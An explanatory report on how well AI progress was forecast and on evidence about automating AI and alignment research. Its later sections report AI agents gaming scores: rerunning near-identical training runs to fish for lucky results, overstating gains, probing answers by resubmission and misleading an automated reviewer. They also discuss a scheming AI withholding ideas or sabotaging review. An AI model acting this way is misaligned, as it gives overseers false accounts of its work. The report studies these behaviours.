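How far ahead forecasters looked helps explain some of these exceptions. Epoch's forecasters looked one year ahead and the tournament's looked three, and an underestimate of a fast trend grows with time. If a quantity doubles every year and a forecaster expects it to grow by 50% a year, the forecast is 25% too low after one year and 58% too low after three. So part of the apparent effect of fast feedback may come from the shorter forecasting period.

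The source of a forecast also matters. Most of the overoptimistic forecasts about medicine came from people with a product to sell or a company to fund, while most of the overcautious ones about mathematics came from panels with nothing to sell. If AI companies had made every forecast in both fields, the errors might all have been optimistic, as Hassabis's were. The tournament partly avoids this problem because neither set of questions was about the participants' own products.

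The sample is also very small. The forecasts in all four slow cases (hydrogen, carbon capture, Recursion and Isomorphic) were too optimistic, but that would happen one time in 16 if errors were equally likely in both directions. There are more fast cases, but they are not independent, since better language models raise the scores on several tests at once. The cases are also mostly well-known ones rather than a random sample.

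The pattern therefore justifies more skepticism about a predicted date for a new medicine than for a proof, but it is too weak to show how many years to add or subtract. The expert panel could provide a better test because the same people forecast both mathematics in 2030 and drug sales in 2040, with their probabilities recorded in advance.

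## Automated AI research: claims and tests

In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. An AI system that is good at this work could help build its successor, whereas a new drug, for example, doesn't help chemists design the next one. Developers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems build their successors without human help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for," according to The Decoder.

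### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Sam Altman announced two goals for OpenAI in a livestream in October 2025. He said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). OpenAI described the researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (Briefly, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). Asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, Altman said he would rather set this goal and "define what that means" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*).

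On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern, "according to our measurements." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

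The claim is plausible by that definition, because an intern may need direction, but it is hard to check. OpenAI did not say how often a system must succeed to count as an intern, and another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded. The 2028 goal is much more demanding because the AI researcher is supposed to work autonomously.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system it said could propose an idea in machine learning, write and run the code, and turn the results into a paper, all for about $15. Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested it independently in 2025. Coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail, its papers cited a median of five sources, and it presented well-known techniques as new. The three researchers still considered it a significant step because it produced a complete, if poor, paper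 with only a few hours of human work.

A second version did not need code templates written by people. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers generated by this version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why passing peer review is weak evidence of good research. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.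 Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but its staff had picked them from a larger set of generated papers.

### Two tests of open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers, so that the answers could not be looked up, and gave each one to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the details better than most reviewers.

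The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with promising ideas similar to the authors' own, then discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

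Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Two leaders of the project, Kapoor and Narayanan, are also known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, and they acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this could influence how they do the research. They recruited colleagues with different views and released the expert reviews. The scores were so low that grading bias is unlikely to explain them entirely.

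Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of specialized chip time and no internet access, and neither had seen the published technique. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

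Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better, and their private reasoning shows they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. If a useless method scores 50 on average with a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the best of 20 runs will score about 51.9 on average, which looks like an improvement. A person therefore has to check everything such an agent reports.

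Newer models were probably trained on the human paper, so data leakage may have inflated their scores. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reproducing the published technique without attribution, but it did not match the original. This suggests that implementation is an obstacle as well as a lack of ideas, because the models had trouble carrying out even a published technique.

Agents do much better when the goal is a single number that a computer can measure. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had them try to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

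Both tests of open-ended research used models that their developers have since replaced, and at the current pace models can improve a lot in a few months. In the more recent *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The tasks came from one research group and were not machine learning experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the newest models would do in the earlier tests.

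### Anthropic's figures

An AI system that cannot run a research project alone may still speed up the people who do. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

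The first figure is the share of code that Claude writes, which doesn't show how much faster the work goes. Suppose engineers used to write 100 useful changes a week. If they now write 10 and Claude writes 90, Claude's share is 90% and output has not changed. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 900, its share is also 90%, but output is ten times as high. Even then, the added changes may be worth less than the original 100, and people may spend much of their time reviewing them.

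The 26% figure is also weak because Anthropic's own models rated who had led each piece of work. Bao and colleagues compared AI judges with scientists and found that the AI judges can be lenient. Even an accurate 26% would not measure speed, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work and do it no faster than people did. The rise from under 1% in six months is more informative, if the ratings were consistent, because it shows how quickly the company is handing over work to Claude.

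Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic from the amount of code the company merged. Anthropic had reported merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa argues that, under standard economic models, this increase implies that researchers' effective output more than doubled, though not that it rose eightfold, since coding is only part of their job. The argument assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

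### Felt speed and measured speed

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be unreliable, as a randomized trial by METR showed in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

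That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how fast programmers are now. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to do any of their tasks without AI and kept the tasks where it would help most out of the study. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but could not reliably measure by how much.

The gap between what people feel and what is measured still matters because companies use staff surveys as evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a report on its models' risks. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not agree that the survey showed this. In its own survey, METR asks separately about speed and the value of the work, because someone who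 finishes twice as many tasks may be adding the less important ones. METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best public estimate of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it does not depend on surveys or lines of code. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

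This is based on an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

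METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the speed had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called a factor above 2 plausible.

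The exact number matters because a doubling due to AI is a formal warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

### The forecast for 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its AI forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.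 Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

To get from a speedup today to such AI within a year or so, the speedup has to compound. A simple model shows how. At twice the old speed, two years' worth of progress takes one year. Suppose each such step multiplies the speed by *r*. The next step takes 1/*r* years and the one after that 1/*r*², so the total time for all future steps is

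1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … = r / (r − 1)

If *r* is 2, this comes to 2 years, so progress becomes extremely fast within that time. If *r* is 1.1, it takes 11 years, and if *r* is 1, progress stays at twice the old speed. Cotra's own extrapolation, which she calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year. One year of acceleration at one company is too little evidence to estimate *r*, let alone to show that it will stay constant.

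METR's figure also describes progress on well-specified tasks, whereas replacing the best researchers would require the judgment that was missing in Kirgis and colleagues' test. That judgment may improve along with other abilities, but the benchmark scores do not show it improving. However, expert panels recently underestimated AI progress in mathematics by a wide margin, so sounding early is not a good reason to dismiss the 2027 forecast.

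### Whether experiments and computing power will limit the pace

The main argument for slower progress is that AI research requires experiments, which need chips. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as others disappear. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI may need data from the real world, and that some bottlenecks are invisible until others are gone. For example, companies did not realize how much electrical infrastructure they would need until they began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

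How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, for instance by designing smaller or better experiments. Let *L* be the amount of research labor, human and AI, and *C* the computing power for experiments, both set at 1 today. If labor can partly replace computing power, the speed of progress might be

√(L × C)

If it mostly can't, the speed might be

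2 / (1/L + 1/C)

which is Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. The table keeps *C* at 1.

| Research labor multiplied by | Speed if labor can partly replace computing power | Speed if it mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.0 |

These formulas are illustrations, but they show why people who agree about what AI can do may disagree completely about how fast it will improve. The speedup of 1.8 that METR's figures imply fits both columns, because it could come from about three times as much research labor with the speedup still far from its limit, or from ten times as much with the limit close. If computing power grows no faster than before and the speedup goes well beyond 2, the last column must be wrong. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI write that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize, and recommend experiments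 to settle it.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI research faces a bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's assessment that nobody has yet observed a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. However, OpenAI's data suggest that chips are scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips in use for such models fell by 59% within a week. Researchers on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. They evidently had experiments waiting for chips, although those experiments may have been less valuable.

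### Comparison with earlier fields

Automated AI research is most like mathematics when a computer can score the result, such as the number of steps a training run takes. But Lean rejects an invalid proof every time an agent submits it, while a benchmark score can rise by chance if an agent repeats the run often enough, and agents exploited this in the Epoch AI test. Open-ended questions have no automatic score, and the best available check was the opinion of experts who had spent months on the problem.

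In that respect the field is more like the A-Lab, where the argument over the results took far longer than the experiments. AI companies can settle many of their arguments sooner by building the new technique into a model and seeing whether the model improves.

The comparison with drugs supports the skeptics only in part. Drug companies, like AI companies, sped up the early steps first, while the slow, expensive final test stayed the same. For an AI company, that test is a large training run, where a technique that works on a small model may fail. But a training run takes weeks or months, while clinical trials take years and require patients. The long delays in medicine are therefore a poor guide to how long AI research will take.

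In the earlier fields, results did not improve the tools that produced them. AlphaFold did not make the next AlphaFold easier to build, and rentosertib will not speed up the next trial. If AI research does greatly improve its own tools, forecasts based on those fields will underestimate how fast it progresses. METR's estimate is the first substantial public evidence that this might be happening, but it covers only one company and about one year.

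## What the record implies for automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. If AI speeds up the work that makes models more capable while people keep doing alignment research by hand, alignment will fall behind. This is the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do much of the alignment research too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that safely building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) may take a huge amount of work.

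Under the plan, people would only have to build an AI system that they can trust and that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. That system would work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one. Carlsmith reasons that building the first system can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

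On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to carry out this plan, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal, according to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years." OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It also attached a test to its promise, which AI companies seldom do, by saying in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

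Jan Leike gave milestones for OpenAI's Superalignment team in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly built one by mid-2026 if models were capable enough. It had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and found it "just not very useful." Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

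OpenAI's long-term safety team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said it never received that share. Quartz reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the actual share at 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August.

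OpenAI has seven months left before the deadline, but the team is gone. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that it is still unknown how to align models whose actions people can no longer understand, although he was more optimistic than ever. It would be very surprising if OpenAI convinced the field by July 2027 that it had solved the problem. The team had less than a quarter of the time and little of the computing power planned for it, so its end is better evidence of how firmly a company holds to such promises than of whether the plan can work.

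### The argument for the plan

The case for automating alignment research rests on three premises:

1. Much of the work has results that someone can check.
2. AI models can do that work.
3. People can judge the rest well enough, perhaps with help from AI.

Leike lists areas where researchers now have a number to improve, to support the first premise. One is automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave in invented situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third model grades the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025.

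Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people evaluate the work. Some of it has a simple score. Some resembles ordinary science, where researchers design experiments and argue about what the results mean. The rest is conceptual, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for or whether the evidence shows that a model is safe, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds.

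Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that no score measures what people most want to know, which is whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe if it had the chance. Because nobody can safely give it that chance, researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how much these reveal about the real danger. The first premise therefore holds for many results, but much less for their interpretation.

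### Anthropic's experiment with weak teachers

The best-known test of the second premise is an April 2026 experiment that Anthropic describes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The experiment focused on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

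The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training closes:

score = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% by training on correct answers, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time in total, which cost about $18,000. One of their simpler methods, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them.

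*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents also gamed the score in ways the team had not predicted. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one answer, resubmit and learn from the new score which was right. On math problems, an agent ignored the teacher and picked the most common answer. On coding problems, it ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

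Even without cheating, 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were practicing on the test. The best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to math, but only 0.47 on code. Another method scored 0.75 on math and made results on code worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method poorly, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets.

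### Repairing ten known failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

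The agents had to improve results on three to five tests of each behavior at once, and their score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

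The gains carried over better this time. For all ten behaviors, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke the behavior. When the agents optimized for only one test, the results did not generalize.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more telling result is that 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction,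 which suggests that good initial ideas were not the bottleneck.

In a test closer to the actual plan, the same team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that kind of audit, which covered only the ten chosen behaviors.

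These experiments support the second premise only for problems that people have already defined and learned to measure. In open-ended research, agents have done badly on questions about AI in general.

### Whether people can judge the rest

Leike defends the third premise mainly by arguing that evaluating research is easier than doing it. A reader can recognize a good paper without being able to write one, and an AI critic can point out a bug that the reader would have missed. In Wen and colleagues' experience, verifying their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

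Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, and Carlsmith thinks this is a reason to distrust their judgment of conceptual work in particular. Leike reported that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make the problem worse. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people overlook. Some will be unlike human errors. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

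Their most important objection is that AI-written studies may share the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies all find a new model safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all fail if it is, the chance is at least one in 20. Human scientists share assumptions too, but copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots.

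Carlsmith's answer is to automate the checkable research first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach the right answers with the model's help. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, in which people use AI to look for answers that only the experts know. Success would be evidence for the third premise, though string theorists agree much more than alignment researchers do about what a correct result looks like.

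### How much checking limits the speedup

In 2023 Leike wanted AI to take over 99 or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which would produce up to 100 or 1,000 times as much of it. Amdahl's law gives these figures if the automated tasks take no time at all. But people have to check the results. Suppose, as an invented figure, that checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it used to. The automated share then goes only 10 times as fast, and with 99% automated the overall speedup is

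1 / (0.01 + 0.99/10) = 9.2

| Share of tasks automated | No checking | Checking takes 1% of the old time | Checking takes 10% of the old time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times | 9.2 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 91 times | 9.9 times |

If checking takes 10% of the time the research used to take, raising automation from 99% to 99.9% saves almost no time, while faster checking saves a lot. A laboratory in a hurry could also speed up by checking less. Leike notes that people currently spend very little of their research time on decisions that require taste, but the share spent on those decisions would grow as AI took over the rest.

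### Comparing alignment work with earlier fields

Alignment research contains work that resembles several of the fields where AI already has a record.

| Kind of work | How people check it | How soon | Closest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A program checks every step | Almost at once | Mathematics |
| Benchmark results | Tests the researcher has not seen | Within hours | Protein structure prediction |
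| Claims about how a network works inside | Experiments that rule out other explanations | Days to months | New materials |
| Predictions about more capable models | Observing those models | Once they exist | Drug discovery |

AI's record is best in mathematics, where problems such as the Riemann hypothesis have agreed formal statements. That success is hard to repeat in alignment because there is no accepted formal definition of an honest AI, and a flawless proof about the wrong definition would give false comfort. Leike hoped in 2023 that formal guarantees would play some part in aligning superintelligence, but he did not know what was feasible.

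The hidden tests that Chen and colleagues used work much like CASP, the blind contest that showed how accurate AlphaFold was. But a model may behave better if it recognizes a test, a problem CASP doesn't have because testing a prediction doesn't change how a protein folds. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated, and removed that data. The final model was less aware and better behaved. Leike concludes that test awareness explains little of the recent improvement, but he can't say whether this is true of other companies' models.

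Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, has the same weakness as the A-Lab's X-ray analysis, because more than one explanation can fit the data. OpenAI researchers once found a neuron that responded to text about Canada. To show that it represents Canada, they would need to check that it does not respond to similar text about other things. Filan mentions neurons that seemed to have a single meaning in Wikipedia articles but responded to much else in other text. AI can produce such explanations in bulk. GPT-4 described every neuron in the older model GPT-2, but most of the descriptions were poor. Interpretability researchers do have better data than chemists, because they can record every neuron exactly, change any of them and run the experiment again.

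Using tests on today's models to make predictions about future ones is most like using tests in mice to predict how a drug will work in people. People can still read and understand most of what today's models do, which Leike calls alignment "on easy mode," and a method that works on these models may fail on one whose work people can't follow. Drug companies can discover such failures in trials, which expose a limited number of patients and stop if something goes wrong. With a sufficiently capable AI, developers might discover the error only after deploying it, when it could be too late to correct. Moving to more capable models in small steps, as the plan proposes, helps only if the failures at each step are visible and harmless enough to learn from.

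### When the researcher may be misaligned

Automated alignment research also differs from all these cases because the AI doing it might have aims of its own, which AlphaFold and the A-Lab's robots did not. Its results would also affect how people train and restrain its successors. Human science has always had some fraud, but as Carlsmith points out, its methods of evaluation have not generally had to withstand a lot of deliberate sabotage.

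A scheming AI, meaning one that secretly pursues its own aims, could hold back its best ideas or insert errors designed to escape review. Careful checking might catch the errors, but reviewers can't check ideas the AI withholds.

In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. The cheating in Anthropic's experiments seems to have been aimed simply at getting a higher score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky result; one described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for example by disguising training data that imitated a forbidden test.

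The 2.4% is a minimum, because it includes only the cheating that was detected. The reviewer that confirmed each case was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did the research, so it may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a monitor would catch an agent that was trying hard.

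Carlsmith thinks that, in an emergency, people could get useful work even from a scheming AI if they could check the work very thoroughly and prevent the AI from doing harm in other ways. He finds the prospect frightening and would look for a different plan first. This approach would also be much less suitable for conceptual research, including judging whether the next model is safe, because people can't check that work as reliably.
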